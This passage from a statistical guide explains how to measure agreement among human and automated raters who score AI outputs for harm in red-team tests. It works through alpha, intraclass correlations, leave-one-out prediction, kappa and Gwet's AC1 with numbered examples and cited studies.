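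That example also has missing scores. The observers left 7 of the 48 cells empty, and one unit had only a single score, which is dropped because there is nothing to compare it with. Alpha uses the remaining 40 scores, and weights the pairs so that an output with four scores counts as four scores, not six pairs. If C had skipped output 8 in the ten-output example, alpha would still be 0.91. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter in a handbook on rater reliability, describes missing ratings as an important problem that the literature often overlooks. Alpha is easy to compute when scores are missing, but it cannot correct the bias that arises when raters choose which outputs to skip. If they skip the outputs they find hardest, alpha will overstate how well the panel agrees. The software package described in *krippendorffsalpha* computes alpha with missing scores and lets users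 supply their own distance function.

Alpha counts a difference in severity as disagreement because *D*ₒ is computed from the raw scores. Replacing rater C with rater D lowers the interval alpha from 0.91 to 0.78. A tester can't tell from this number whether the panel has one rater who consistently scores a point too high or three whose scores scatter at random, and would handle the two cases differently.

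### Correlation and the intraclass correlation

A correlation does not measure differences in severity. The calculation for A and B starts with how far each score is from its rater's average, which is 2.2 for both. Multiplying the two deviations for each output and adding up the products gives 19.6. This total is then divided by the square root of the product of the two raters' sums of squared deviations. Both sums are 21.6, so the correlation is 19.6 / 21.6 = 0.91. The correlation is also 0.91 for A and C and for B and C. For C and D it is 1, because a constant shift makes no difference. Rescaling makes no difference either, so a rater who followed C perfectly but spread the scores half as widely would also have a correlation of 1 with C.

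The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, is stricter about rescaling (that last rater and C would have a consistency ICC of 0.8), works for any number of raters, and lets the tester decide whether severity counts. It estimates the ρ and ρ_A of the score model. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, show how to do this from a complete table with *n* outputs and *k* raters. The calculation needs three quantities called mean squares:

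- *M*ₒ, for outputs, is *k* times the variance of the outputs' average scores.
- *M*ₛ, for severity, is *n* times the variance of the raters' average scores.
- *M*ₑ, for the remainder, measures what is left of each score after removing the output's average and the rater's severity. The tester squares these leftovers, adds them up and divides by (*n* − 1)(*k* − 1).

To compute these variances, we divide by one less than the number of averages, as usual when estimating from a sample. For A, B and C, *M*ₒ is 6.76, *M*ₑ is 0.22, and *M*ₛ is 0 because all three raters have the same average. Replacing C with D changes only *M*ₛ, which becomes 3.33. The table gives the four usual forms of the coefficient.

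| Form of the ICC | Formula | A, B, C | A, B, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, one rater | (*M*ₒ − *M*ₑ) / (*M*ₒ + (*k* − 1)*M*ₑ) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Absolute agreement, one rater | (*M*ₒ − *M*ₑ) / (*M*ₒ + (*k* − 1)*M*ₑ + *k*(*M*ₛ − *M*ₑ)/*n*) | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Consistency, panel mean | (*M*ₒ − *M*ₑ) / *M*ₒ | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Absolute agreement, panel mean | (*M*ₒ − *M*ₑ) / (*M*ₒ + (*M*ₛ − *M*ₑ)/*n*) | 0.97 | 0.92 |

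For one rater, the consistency form is 6.53 / 7.20 = 0.91 with either panel. With D in the panel, the absolute-agreement form adds 3 × (3.33 − 0.22) / 10 = 0.93 to the denominator, which gives 6.53 / 8.13 = 0.80. For A, B and C, the absolute-agreement form gives 0.92, although true absolute agreement cannot exceed consistency. This happens because the raters' averages are closer together than expected by chance, so the formula estimates a slightly negative variance for severity. Setting that variance to zero gives 0.91.

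All four forms require the same raters to score every output. If different people scored each output, the tester has to use a one-way form, which replaces *M*ₑ in the first formula with *M*_w, the average variance of the scores within an output. In a worked example by Shrout and Fleiss, with four judges and six targets, the coefficients for a single judge are 0.17 for the one-way form, 0.29 for absolute agreement and 0.71 for consistency. The consistency of the four judges' mean is 0.91. These figures all come from the same 24 scores, so an ICC reported without its form is almost impossible to interpret.

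### Which form answers which question

Whether severity should count depends on what the raters will do next. If each rater scores a separate batch of outputs after the panel has scored the common set, and the tester pools the results, a harsh rater's batch will look more dangerous than a lenient one's. The absolute-agreement form is then the right one. If the tester is comparing two models and every rater scores outputs from both, the tester can compare the models within each rater's scores and then average the differences. Severity then cancels, so the consistency form applies. Shrout and Fleiss add that a large gap between the two coefficients may be a reason to analyze each rater separately.

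John Bartko rejected the consistency form in the 1970s, arguing that only agreement should ever count as reliability for raters. Shrout and Fleiss call this restriction unwarranted. If the same judges rate everything and the researcher only wants to correlate the judges' mean rating with another variable, differences in the judges' averages do not affect the correlation, and the absolute-agreement form would understate the quality of the data. This argument holds for correlations as long as the panel stays the same, but it does not apply to attack success rates, which shift with the raters' severity.

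Shrout and Fleiss describe the question behind absolute agreement as "whether the judges are interchangeable". An ICC alone does not show whether raters are interchangeable for a particular decision. With rater D in the panel, the ICC is still 0.80, but at a cutoff of 3, the attack success rate is 20% using only rater C's scores and 60% using only rater D's.

The tester must also choose between the form for one rater and the form for the panel mean. If the safety result rests on the average of three scores, the tester needs the panel-mean form. If the three raters will later work alone, the tester needs the single-rater form, which gives a lower figure because only the panel mean benefits from averaging, which cancels part of the remainder. Shrout and Fleiss criticize a study of interpersonal warmth in which 30 observers rated 15 people. The author reported a reliability of 0.90 for the observers'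 mean but drew conclusions about single observers, whose reliability was below 0.30 and was not reported. Shrout and Fleiss recommend reporting both figures in such cases.

The consistency form for the panel mean is identical to Cronbach's alpha, a common measure in psychological testing. Its name makes it easy to confuse with Krippendorff's alpha, which is unrelated. For A, B and C, Cronbach's alpha is 0.97 and Krippendorff's is 0.91.

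### "Moderate" and "substantial" agreement

Many papers describe their coefficients in words, usually with the scale from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). It labels a kappa below 0 "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and did not derive them from data or from the consequences of errors. They offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists rated how certain they were that each patient had multiple sclerosis.

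The example shows that the labels for kappa are generous. The neurologists gave the same diagnosis to 64 of 149 patients from Winnipeg and 33 of 69 from New Orleans, less than half in both groups. The kappas are 0.21 and 0.30, which both count as "fair" agreement. Among the Winnipeg patients, one neurologist considered 84 to be certain cases and the other only 44. That is too little agreement when a patient's treatment depends on the diagnosis.

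Other scales label the same ranges differently. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* compares Landis and Koch's bands with a later version by the statistician Douglas Altman, in which 0 to 0.20 is "poor" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "good". It also makes the more basic objection that what counts as good agreement depends on how the assessment will be used. Ganguli and colleagues summarized coefficients of up to 0.55 as "poor to fair", although 0.55 is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale.

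The same scores can also fall into different bands depending on the formula. A and B are in "fair" agreement by plain kappa, "substantial" with linear weights and "almost perfect" with quadratic ones. Landis and Koch proposed these labels for kappa, and nothing in their paper justifies applying them to alpha or the ICC.

Testers therefore have to derive the minimum acceptable coefficient from the decision they are making, before they see the scores. A modest single-rater coefficient may be enough to compare two models' average harm over hundreds of outputs, because much of the disagreement between raters averages out. The same coefficient may be far too low if one rater's verdict on one output can delay a release. In that case, the tester would also want to know how often two raters fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. A useful report gives that rate next to the coefficient and states the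 formula, the scale, and whether the coefficient applies to one rater or to the panel mean.

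## Predicting each rater's scores from the others'

Alpha and the ICC each describe a whole panel with one number, whereas leave-one-out prediction gives a number for each rater. The tester sets one rater aside, predicts that rater's scores from the remaining raters', and repeats this for every member of the panel. (Researchers also use "leave-one-out" for recomputing a study's conclusion without one rater, which is a different exercise.)

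### Three ways to predict a rater

The tester first picks a rule for predicting one rater's score from the other raters' scores. If the rule contains numbers that have to be estimated, such as the slope of a line, the tester estimates them on some of the outputs, predicts the rater's scores on the rest, and repeats this until every output has been held out. With a small table, the tester can hold out one output at a time. Outputs that share a prompt or a conversation should be held out together, because otherwise the tester will fit the rule on outputs very similar to the ones used to test it.

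A common measure of how good the predictions are is R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances of the rater's scores from their own average)

An R² of 1 means every prediction was exact. An R² of 0 means the predictions were no better than guessing the rater's average score each time, and worse predictions make R² negative.

The simplest predictor is the plain mean of the others' scores, which needs no fitting. For rater C in the ten-output example, the mean of A and B is off by half a point on outputs 2, 3, 6 and 7, off by one point on outputs 4 and 5, and exact on the rest. The squared errors add up to 3. The squared distances of C's scores from their own mean add up to 21.6, so R² is 1 − 3 / 21.6 = 0.86. The correlation between C and the mean of A and B is 0.93.

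Rater D scores every output one point higher than C, so the same predictions are much less accurate for D. The squared errors add up to 13 and R² falls to 0.40, although the correlation is still 0.93.

Regressing each rater's scores on the mean of A and B removes this penalty. The fitted line is 0.11 + 0.95 × the mean for C and 1.11 + 0.95 × the mean for D. For both raters, R² on the outputs used for fitting is the square of the correlation, or 0.86. This predictor matches the definition of predictability because its slope and intercept adjust for any constant shift or rescaling.

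The tester can also enter each of the other raters' scores into the regression as a separate predictor, with its own weight. This can help if one rater is careless and should count for less. Here, A and B predict C's scores equally well, so they get equal weights, and the predictions for the outputs used to fit the regression do not change. But the regression now has one more number to estimate, and its predictions for held-out outputs get worse.

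| Predictor | C, fitted outputs | C, held-out outputs | D, fitted outputs | D, held-out outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean of A and B | no fitting | 0.86 | no fitting | 0.40 |
| Regression on the mean | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Regression on A and B separately | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

The plain mean is the best predictor for C, who is as severe as A and B, and the worst for D. A tester can compute R² both ways and use the gap between the two values to find raters who differ from the others mainly in severity or in how widely they spread their scores.

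D's scores are therefore predictable, but D is not interchangeable with A or B. With a cutoff at 3, D's scores give an attack success rate of 60%, while A's and B's each give 20%. Even the fitted line's predictions would not reproduce D's verdicts. When the tester holds out each output in turn, the line predicts a score just above 3 for output 4, which D scored 2, and scores below 3 for outputs 5, 6 and 7, which D scored 3. It gets six of the ten verdicts right, no better than the plain mean. The high R² comes mostly from outputs 9 and 10.

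The tester should report the result for every rater as well as the average. In a panel of A, B and D, predicting each rater's scores from the plain mean of the other two gives an R² of 0.75 for both A and B and 0.40 for D, so the average of 0.63 describes none of them. A and B also score lower than they would with C in the panel, because D's severity has shifted the mean that predicts them. Since one unusual rater can lower everyone's result, the tester should check which rater has the lowest R² before concluding that the whole panel is inconsistent.

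### Predicting categories

Categories such as types of harm can't be averaged, so the tester predicts the left-out rater's choice from the others' most common answer. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this procedure in *HREF* to compare automated judges with people. For each of 1,752 pairs of AI responses, four annotators chose the response that followed the user's instruction better or called a tie. The team left out each annotator in turn and found the most common answer among the other three, choosing at random when answers were equally common. The left-out annotator gave that answer 67.0% of the time. Annotators agreed least on open questions (59.5%) and most on questions about numerical data (74.3%).

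The 67.0% figure is not corrected for chance. Picking one of the two responses at random matched the most common answer 48.2% of the time, so 67.0% is only 18.8 percentage points better than guessing.

Lyu and colleagues tested each automated judge against the same sets of three annotators, which made the comparison with people fair. The best single method, a language model that also saw a human-written response, matched 67.9% of the time. A composite method reached 69.4%, but its lead over the annotators is partly due to selection. For each of 11 task types, the team had chosen the method that agreed best with these same annotations, and some of those methods probably came first by luck. A new set of annotations would have given a fairer estimate.

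Lyu and colleagues took the procedure from AlpacaEval, an earlier automatic evaluator. Its developers advise against using it in place of human evaluation for high-stakes decisions such as whether to release a model (*alpaca eval*).

In a panel of three, this procedure gives the same result as ordinary percent agreement between pairs. If the two remaining raters agree, their shared score is also the score of either one. If they disagree, breaking the tie at random is the same as picking one of them at random. For the exact scores of A, B and C in the ten-output example, both methods give 60%. The tester needs at least three raters besides the one being predicted before a majority can outvote one rater's mistake.

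### The effect of panel size

Leave-one-out correlations rise with the number of raters in the reference, even if nobody's judgment improves. The score model gives the size of this effect. Suppose that the tester compares one rater with the mean of *m* others. The rater's scores have a variance of σₒ² + σₑ². Averaging the others keeps the whole output effect but cuts the variance of the remainder to σₑ²/*m*, because independent remainders partly cancel. Severity does not affect a correlation. The output effect is all that the rater and the mean have in common, so their covariance, the average product of their deviations, is σₒ². Dividing this by the square root of the product of the two variances gives

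*r* = σₒ² / √((σₒ² + σₑ²)(σₒ² + σₑ²/*m*)) = ρ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*m*)

For raters A, B and C, ρ is 0.91 and *m* is 2, so the formula gives the 0.93 found above. The table shows the expected correlation when ρ is 0.5.

| Number of other raters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected correlation | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Real ratings can follow this formula closely. In *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of semantics with 8 to 20 human ratings per item, the reliability of the mean of eight raters was between 0.72 and 0.84, depending on the condition. This implies a ρ between 0.24 and 0.40, for which the formula predicts a correlation between 0.37 and 0.54 between one rater and the mean of four others. The measured correlations were 0.37, 0.39 and 0.54.

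Testers therefore can't directly compare leave-one-out correlations from panels of different sizes. Suppose the average correlation is 0.60 for a panel of three and 0.65 for a panel of ten. Solving the formula for ρ gives 0.52 for the panel of three and 0.47 for the panel of ten, so the smaller panel is more consistent. Alternatively, the tester can predict each rater's scores in the larger panel from two others drawn at random, repeat this many times and average the results.

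The plain mean can also predict poorly in small panels. Even if all the raters are equally severe, its expected R² is 1 − (1 − ρ)(1 + 1/*m*), because the prediction error contains both the rater's remainder and those of the others. This is negative whenever ρ is below 1/(*m* + 1). With two other raters and a ρ of 0.3, R² would be about −0.05, even though the raters partly agree. A regression on the mean corrects for this by pulling its predictions towards the rater's average, and its expected R² would be about 0.14 if the tester had enough outputs to estimate the line well. The plain mean can therefore have a negative R² even when the others' scores are useful for prediction.

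### Leaving the rater in the average

A common mistake is to correlate each rater with the mean of the whole panel, including the rater's own scores. The rater's remainder then appears on both sides of the comparison, and the expected correlation for a panel of *k* raters becomes

*r* = √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*)

If three raters' scores are unrelated, ρ is 0, and each rater's correlation with the mean of the other two should also be 0. The formula instead gives √(1/3), or 0.58, because each rater's own scores make up a third of the mean. A proper leave-one-out calculation also gives 0.58 for three raters when ρ is 0.5. Without a description of the method, a reader who sees 0.58 can't tell whether the raters are moderately consistent or their scores are unrelated.

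In *LongWebBench* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), three annotators scored 100 AI-generated webpages from 0 to 10 for how faithfully they reproduced an original page. The correlations between pairs of annotators were 0.78, 0.79 and 0.85. The correlations between each annotator and the average of all three were higher, between 0.92 and 0.95. Zhao and colleagues attributed the rise to averaging, which suppresses individual noise.

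The mean of the three pairwise correlations is 0.81. Using that as ρ, the formula that includes the rater in the average gives 0.93, which is also the average of the reported figures. Leaving the rater out gives about 0.85, so averaging explains only about a third of the rise from 0.81 to 0.93. If the annotators spread their scores equally widely, their individual correlations with the average of the other two would be about 0.82, 0.87 and 0.86. The annotators were still fairly consistent, but much of the apparent near-unanimity came from comparing each annotator with an average that included their own scores.

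The same error can affect comparisons between groups of raters. Cumlin (2026), in *RHO-PERFECT*, examined a method from speech research that repeatedly draws half the raters and correlates their average scores with those of the full set. On one collection of speech recordings, the method gave a reliability of 0.72, but the average scores of two separate halves had a correlation of only 0.30. Cumlin thinks the method probably overestimates reliability because the full set includes the drawn raters' scores. Including a rater's own scores in the average matters less in large panels. With a ρ of 0.37 and 80 raters, it raises the expected correlation only from 0.60 to 0.62.

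### Fitting too many raters to too few outputs

A regression can also find a pattern in scores that have none. Suppose that eight people score 15 outputs at random, and the tester fits a regression that predicts one of them from the other seven. With *k* raters and *n* outputs, the expected R² on the fitted outputs is

(*k* − 1) / (*n* − 1)

For this panel the average R² is 7/14, or 0.5, so the regression appears to explain half the variation in scores that are pure noise. This happens because each extra predictor, even a useless one, accounts on average for 1/(*n* − 1) of the variation. R² also varies widely from sample to sample. If the noise is normally distributed, R² will exceed 0.7 about one time in seven.

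Panels of this size occur in practice. RAND's study of biological attack plans had 15 teams and eight adjudicators, four of them biologists and four security experts. A regression that pooled all eight would have this problem. Analyzing the two groups separately would reduce the expected R² for noise to 3/14, or 0.21. If there are as many raters as outputs, the regression will normally fit perfectly, whatever the scores.

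Testing on held-out outputs exposes the problem, because a chance pattern will not help predict new outputs. For random scores, R² on held-out outputs will usually be negative. Statistical software also reports an "adjusted" R², which lowers the in-sample R² according to the number of predictors. With eight raters and 15 outputs, an R² of 0.5 becomes an adjusted R² of 0. But the adjustment only corrects the average, so a single sample can still produce a high value by chance.

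Another remedy is to estimate fewer coefficients. A regression on the mean of the other raters' scores has only one predictor, however many raters there are, so its expected R² for pure noise on 15 outputs is 1/14, or 0.07. Using each of the other raters as a separate predictor makes sense only when outputs greatly outnumber raters. With eight raters and 100 outputs, the expected R² for pure noise is also 0.07.

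### Human ceilings for automated graders

Red-team exercises can produce far more outputs than people can score, so developers often use a language model or other software as the grader. They usually validate it by correlating its scores with the average human score for a sample of outputs. Because that average contains noise, even a perfect grader's correlation would be below 1. Leave-one-out prediction provides a human baseline by measuring how well a typical rater's scores match the average of the other raters' scores.

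Researchers often call this value a ceiling, but a good grader can exceed it. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, distinguish it from the correlation that an ideal grader would reach. A person's scores contain that person's own remainder, which lowers the correlation. An ideal grader would report each output's true score, with no remainder of its own, and only the noise in the human average would hold it back. Its correlation with the mean of *k* raters is the square root of the panel-mean reliability, which an ICC estimates:

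*r* = √(ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*))

With a ρ of 0.5 and three raters, this is 0.87, while one more human rater would reach only 0.61 against the same mean.

Wan, Lin and Kreiss had 304 people rate how strongly they associated physical descriptions such as "a chiseled jawline" with women, men or non-binary people, then compared the average ratings with those of 16 language models. For women and non-binary people, the models' correlations were close to the leave-one-out value or above it. The researchers point out that models can occasionally exceed either reference value because of sampling noise. But noise isn't needed to explain why a model exceeds the leave-one-out value, since a grader that is less erratic than a typical person should exceed it.

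Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, derived both values for quadratic weighted kappa, the usual measure in automated essay grading. His "human-like ceiling" is the square root of the product of the single-rater reliability and the panel-mean reliability, which is another form of the formula for one rater against the mean of *m* others. He also showed that agreement between two human raters, which many researchers had used as the ceiling, is too low a target, because an automated grader is compared with the average of two raters, which is less noisy than the single rater a human is compared with.

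His results for essays by English learners show how judging a grader against the agreement between two human raters can mislead. Averaged over six traits such as grammar and vocabulary, the kappa between two human raters was 0.50, the human-like ceiling was 0.58, and the ideal ceiling was 0.82. A grader based on BERT, an older language model, reached 0.54. It seems to surpass human raters when compared with the 0.50, but it did worse than another human rater would have. A more elaborate grader from another study reached 0.69, above the human-like ceiling but well below the ideal one, although that study divided the essays differently.

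Other studies have compared language models with people on unequal terms. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive 56% of the time, whereas a language model agreed with the human majority 72% of the time. A majority is easier to match than an individual, so these percentages don't show that the model was better than a person. The study also made a fairer comparison by removing one person at a time. In 84% of cases, the model agreed with the remaining annotators at least as often as the removed person did. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measures the advantage of a majority directly. With the texts and the models' answers unchanged, switching from individual human coders to the majority vote of three raised Krippendorff's alpha between models and people by 0.08 on average.

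Alternatively, testers can compare both the grader and each human rater with a single rater, as in *EUDAIMONIA*. The average kappa there was 0.71 between the automated judge and one annotator, and 0.76 between two annotators. If testers prefer averages, they should compare the grader and each left-out rater with the average of the same remaining raters. The choice of reference raters can also affect the result. In *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026), a language model's correlation with the human consensus fell from 0.76 to 0.72 when the team removed one of five sources of human ratings.

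The automated grader in *LongWebBench* was only slightly less accurate than a typical person, but the annotators' inflated correlations make it look clearly inferior. Its scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the average of the three annotators, compared with 0.92 to 0.95 for the annotators themselves. A fourth annotator with the same ρ as the other three would reach about 0.86 against that average, and an ideal grader would reach 0.96.

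A grader can beat most individual raters and still be a poor substitute for a small panel. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), a GPT-5 judge correlated with the group mean better than 29 of 36 participants did, but only about as well as the average of two randomly chosen participants. If the correlation between two raters (ρ) is 0.5, one rater's scores have an expected correlation of 0.71 with the mean of a very large population of raters, compared with 0.82 for the average of two raters and 0.95 for the average of ten. Averaging several runs of the judge helped only modestly, probably because the runs shared many errors.

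How well a typical rater performs also depends on whether the tester uses the mean or the median. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters scored 140 samples from speaking tests. Their rank correlations with the consensus had a mean of 0.62 and a median of 0.73, so a minority of weak raters must have pulled the mean down. A grader with a correlation of 0.70 would do better than the mean rater but worse than the median one. The ideal ceiling was 0.99, because the mean of 80 raters' scores has very little noise.

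Standard ICC formulas assume that every output has the same number of scores and the same amount of noise. Cumlin's method drops both assumptions. For each output, the tester divides the variance of its scores by the number of scores, which estimates the noise in that output's average. Call the mean of these values *N*, and the variance of the outputs' average scores *V*. The ceiling is then

*r* = √((*V* − *N*) / *V*)

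For A, B and C in the ten-output example, *V* is 2.25 and *N* is 0.07, which gives 0.98. Cumlin recommends at least 50 outputs with three scores each, so ten outputs are too few to make this figure reliable.

The square of this ceiling estimates the correlation between the average scores of two separate panels of the same kind. Cumlin tested this estimate by splitting existing groups of raters in two. In a set of film ratings, with 5 to 583 per film, the two halves correlated at 0.73. His method predicted 0.72 from one half alone, whereas an ICC gave 0.90.

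A ceiling can also help explain why a grader does badly on certain outputs. Cumlin examined a program that predicts how people will rate the quality of speech recordings. Its correlation with the human ratings was 0.87 overall, against a ceiling of 0.95. For recordings with bursts of distortion, the correlation was only 0.39, but the ceiling was also lower, at 0.70. Noisy ratings explain part of the drop, and the program's own errors explain the rest. A red-team developer could run the same check on each type of harm before concluding that a grader is bad at judging one of them, such as chemistry.

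All these ceilings assume that the raters' remainders are independent. Uto warns that if raters are biased in the same direction, averaging does not remove the bias, and the true ceiling may be lower than the formula gives. A grader that rated every output correctly would then disagree with the panel wherever the panel was wrong. However, a grader trained on the panel's scores could learn the bias and agree with the panel more than the correct grader does.

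## When scores bunch together

In the ten-output example, raters A, B and C use only three of the seven possible scores. They give eight outputs a 1 or a 2 and the other two a 5. When scores bunch at one value or in two separate groups, a coefficient can come out very high or very low even if the raters are no less careful.

### A few extreme outputs

Most of the panel's apparent consistency comes from outputs 9 and 10. The table shows what happens when a tester drops them.

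| Measure for A, B and C | All ten outputs | Outputs 1 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of scores within one point | 100% | 100% |
| Pairs of scores that match exactly | 60% | 50% |
| Fleiss's kappa, unweighted | 0.38 | 0 |
| Correlation between two raters | 0.91 | 0 |
| ICC, consistency, one rater | 0.91 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, interval | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| R² for the plain-mean prediction | 0.86 | −0.5 |

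The raters are about as erratic as before, with an estimated remainder variance of 0.29 for the eight outputs and 0.22 for all ten. But the estimated variance between outputs falls from 2.18 to 0, so the ICC is also 0. R² falls for the same reason. The squared errors in predicting C's scores still add up to 3, but the squared distances of those scores from their average now add up to 2 instead of 21.6, so R² is 1 − 3/2 = −0.5.

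The correlation of 0.91 is 19.6 divided by 21.6. All of the 19.6 comes from the gap between the mild outputs, which average 1.5, and the two severe ones, which scored 5. Among the mild outputs, the products of the raters' deviations from 1.5 sum to zero. Three people who recognized outputs 9 and 10 as severe and tossed a coin between 1 and 2 for the rest would, on average, produce correlations about as high.

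A single severe output can be enough to produce a high correlation. If the table had only one, and all the raters gave it a 7, the correlation would be 0.93. A rank correlation limits this effect because it uses only the order of each rater's scores, not the distances between them. For the original ten outputs it is 0.56, still well above the 0 for the mild outputs alone.

A correlation falls when the sample covers only part of the scale, an effect statisticians call range restriction. Testers who deliberately include outputs from every level of severity widen the range and so raise the coefficient. Pooling outputs from different models can do the same. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Van Doren and Ford (2025) had 17 raters score 2,904 responses from four models to harmful requests, half of which included images. The scale ran from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful).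 Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80 for all the responses together but averaged only 0.71 for the separate models, ranging from 0.53 to 0.82. Large differences between the models probably explain part of the pooled figure, since the attack success rate was about 62% for one and 11% for another.

Which of the two figures for the ten-output example is right depends on how the scores will be used. The panel can separate severe outputs from mild ones, so a tester picking out the severe outputs in a similar mixture can rely on the 0.91. A developer deciding which of the eight mild outputs to fix first, or comparing two models that produce only mild outputs, needs the 0, because the panel cannot rank mild outputs. The 0 does not prove that the raters missed anything, since the eight outputs may be equally harmful. Neither figure shows how the panel would handle an output that deserves a 3 or a 4, because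 A, B and C never used those scores.

### Rare labels and the kappa paradox

When most scores fall on a single value, a coefficient can be very low even though the raters agree on almost everything. Suppose two raters label 100 outputs as follows.

| | Rater 2: harmful | Rater 2: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: harmful | 2 | 4 |
| Rater 1: safe | 4 | 90 |

The two raters agree on 92 of the 100 outputs. Each calls 94% of the outputs safe, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or 0.29. *AdversaBench* (2026), a study of automated red teaming, credits Feinstein and Cicchetti with describing this combination of high agreement and low kappa as a paradox in 1990.

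If one rater uses only one label and the other uses two, kappa is 0 because observed and chance agreement are equal. This happened with some of the annotators' labels in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes, although raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for the first and on all 14 for the second. The 0.00 for the second attribute is misleading, because kappa for perfect agreement is 1, or undefined (0 divided by 0) if both raters gave every model the same score.

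Safety tests are prone to this problem because one label often dominates. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore reports percentage agreement alongside kappa and alpha, to separate inconsistent judging from the effect of unbalanced labels. Researchers disagree about how to interpret high agreement with a low kappa. The geospatial study describes the high agreement as genuine and the low kappa as misleading. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), where the raters were language models, cites low kappas as evidence that the high agreement on one category resulted only from unbalanced data.

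Both readings omit how well the raters agree on each label. For the harmful label, agreement is twice the number of outputs that both raters call harmful, divided by the total number of "harmful" verdicts from both raters. The two raters gave 12 such verdicts, and 4 of them had a match, so agreement is 0.33. This means that when one rater called an output harmful, the other agreed a third of the time. For the safe label, agreement is 180/188, or 0.96.

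These figures also need to be compared with chance. If each rater had called 6% of the outputs harmful without looking at them, agreement would be about 0.06 on the harmful label and 0.94 on the safe one. On each label, the raters' actual agreement was 29% of the way from chance to perfect, which is the kappa of 0.29. The low kappa is justified here because the raters often disagree about which outputs are harmful, and calling most outputs safe would have produced most of the 92% agreement.

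### Gwet's AC1 and AC2

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but uses a different estimate of chance agreement:

AC1 = (*p*ₒ − *p*_g) / (1 − *p*_g), where *p*_g = Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ) / (*q* − 1)

Here *q* is the number of labels and πₖ is label *k*'s share of the verdicts. Gwet assumes that raters agree by chance only when they guess, and that a guess is equally likely to be any label. Gwet estimates how often they guess from how evenly the verdicts are spread across the labels. In the example, the formula implies that raters guess on 23% of the outputs. With two labels, half of these guesses would agree, so *p*_g is 0.11 and AC1 is (0.92 − 0.11) / (1 − 0.11), or 0.91.

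One argument for AC1 is that kappa depends on how common each label is. Suppose two raters each recognize 90% of harmful outputs and 95% of safe ones, and make their mistakes independently. If half the outputs are harmful, kappa is 0.72 and AC1 is 0.73. If 2% are harmful, kappa drops to 0.23, although the raters are just as accurate, while AC1 rises to 0.89. AC1 may also vary less from sample to sample. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao, who recommend AC1 when labels are unbalanced and samples are small.

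However, AC1 can be high even when raters never agree on the rare label. Suppose the two raters both call 92 outputs safe, and each calls a different four of the remaining eight harmful. Agreement on the harmful label is then 0 and kappa is −0.04, yet AC1 is still 0.91. Even two raters who each labelled a random 6% of outputs harmful without reading them would have an expected AC1 of 0.87. A high AC1 is therefore weak evidence that a panel can find the rare harmful outputs, which are often the reason for the test.

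Vach and Gerke, whom *Multi-Label Agreement* also cites, object that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model and does not give a better estimate of the same quantity. AC1 relies on an assumption about guessing that cannot be confirmed from the verdicts. Raters may call most outputs safe because they are sure, or because they are inattentive and "safe" is the easy answer. AC1 assumes little guessing in both cases. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, notes that some studies of highly unbalanced labels report both kappa and AC1.

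For ordered scales, Gwet's AC2 adds weights that give partial credit for close scores, as weighted kappa does. It also multiplies *p*_g by *T*/*q*, where *T* is the sum of the weights for all combinations of two scores. For the eight mild outputs in the ten-output example, AC2 with quadratic weights is 0.97, while the ICC is 0. AC2 is high because a one-point difference is small on a seven-point scale. If the tester's software counts only the two scores that the raters used, AC2 is also 0. Testers who report AC2 should therefore state the weights and the number of points on the scale.

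### How the choice of coefficient affects a conclusion

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists judge 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. A second scientist independently judged the criticisms for 27 of the papers. The team used AC1 as their main measure of agreement because the labels were highly unbalanced.

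| Question about each criticism | Criticisms | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| How significant is it? (three levels) | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Does it have enough evidence? | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The scientists were most consistent about significance and least about evidence as measured by kappa, but the order is reversed with AC1. Kim and colleagues call agreement on correctness and evidence "almost perfect", Landis and Koch's label for a kappa above 0.80.

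The table allows a rough estimate of agreement on the rarer labels. Between 7% and 8% of the verdicts on evidence must have been "insufficient", and when one scientist gave that verdict, the other agreed only about one time in five. For "incorrect", the other agreed about two times in five. The scientists therefore agreed much more often on which criticisms were sound than on which were bad. The order of the questions may have made this worse, because the scientists judged the evidence only for criticisms they considered correct and at least marginally significant. This probably removed many of the weakest criticisms and narrowed the range of those left.

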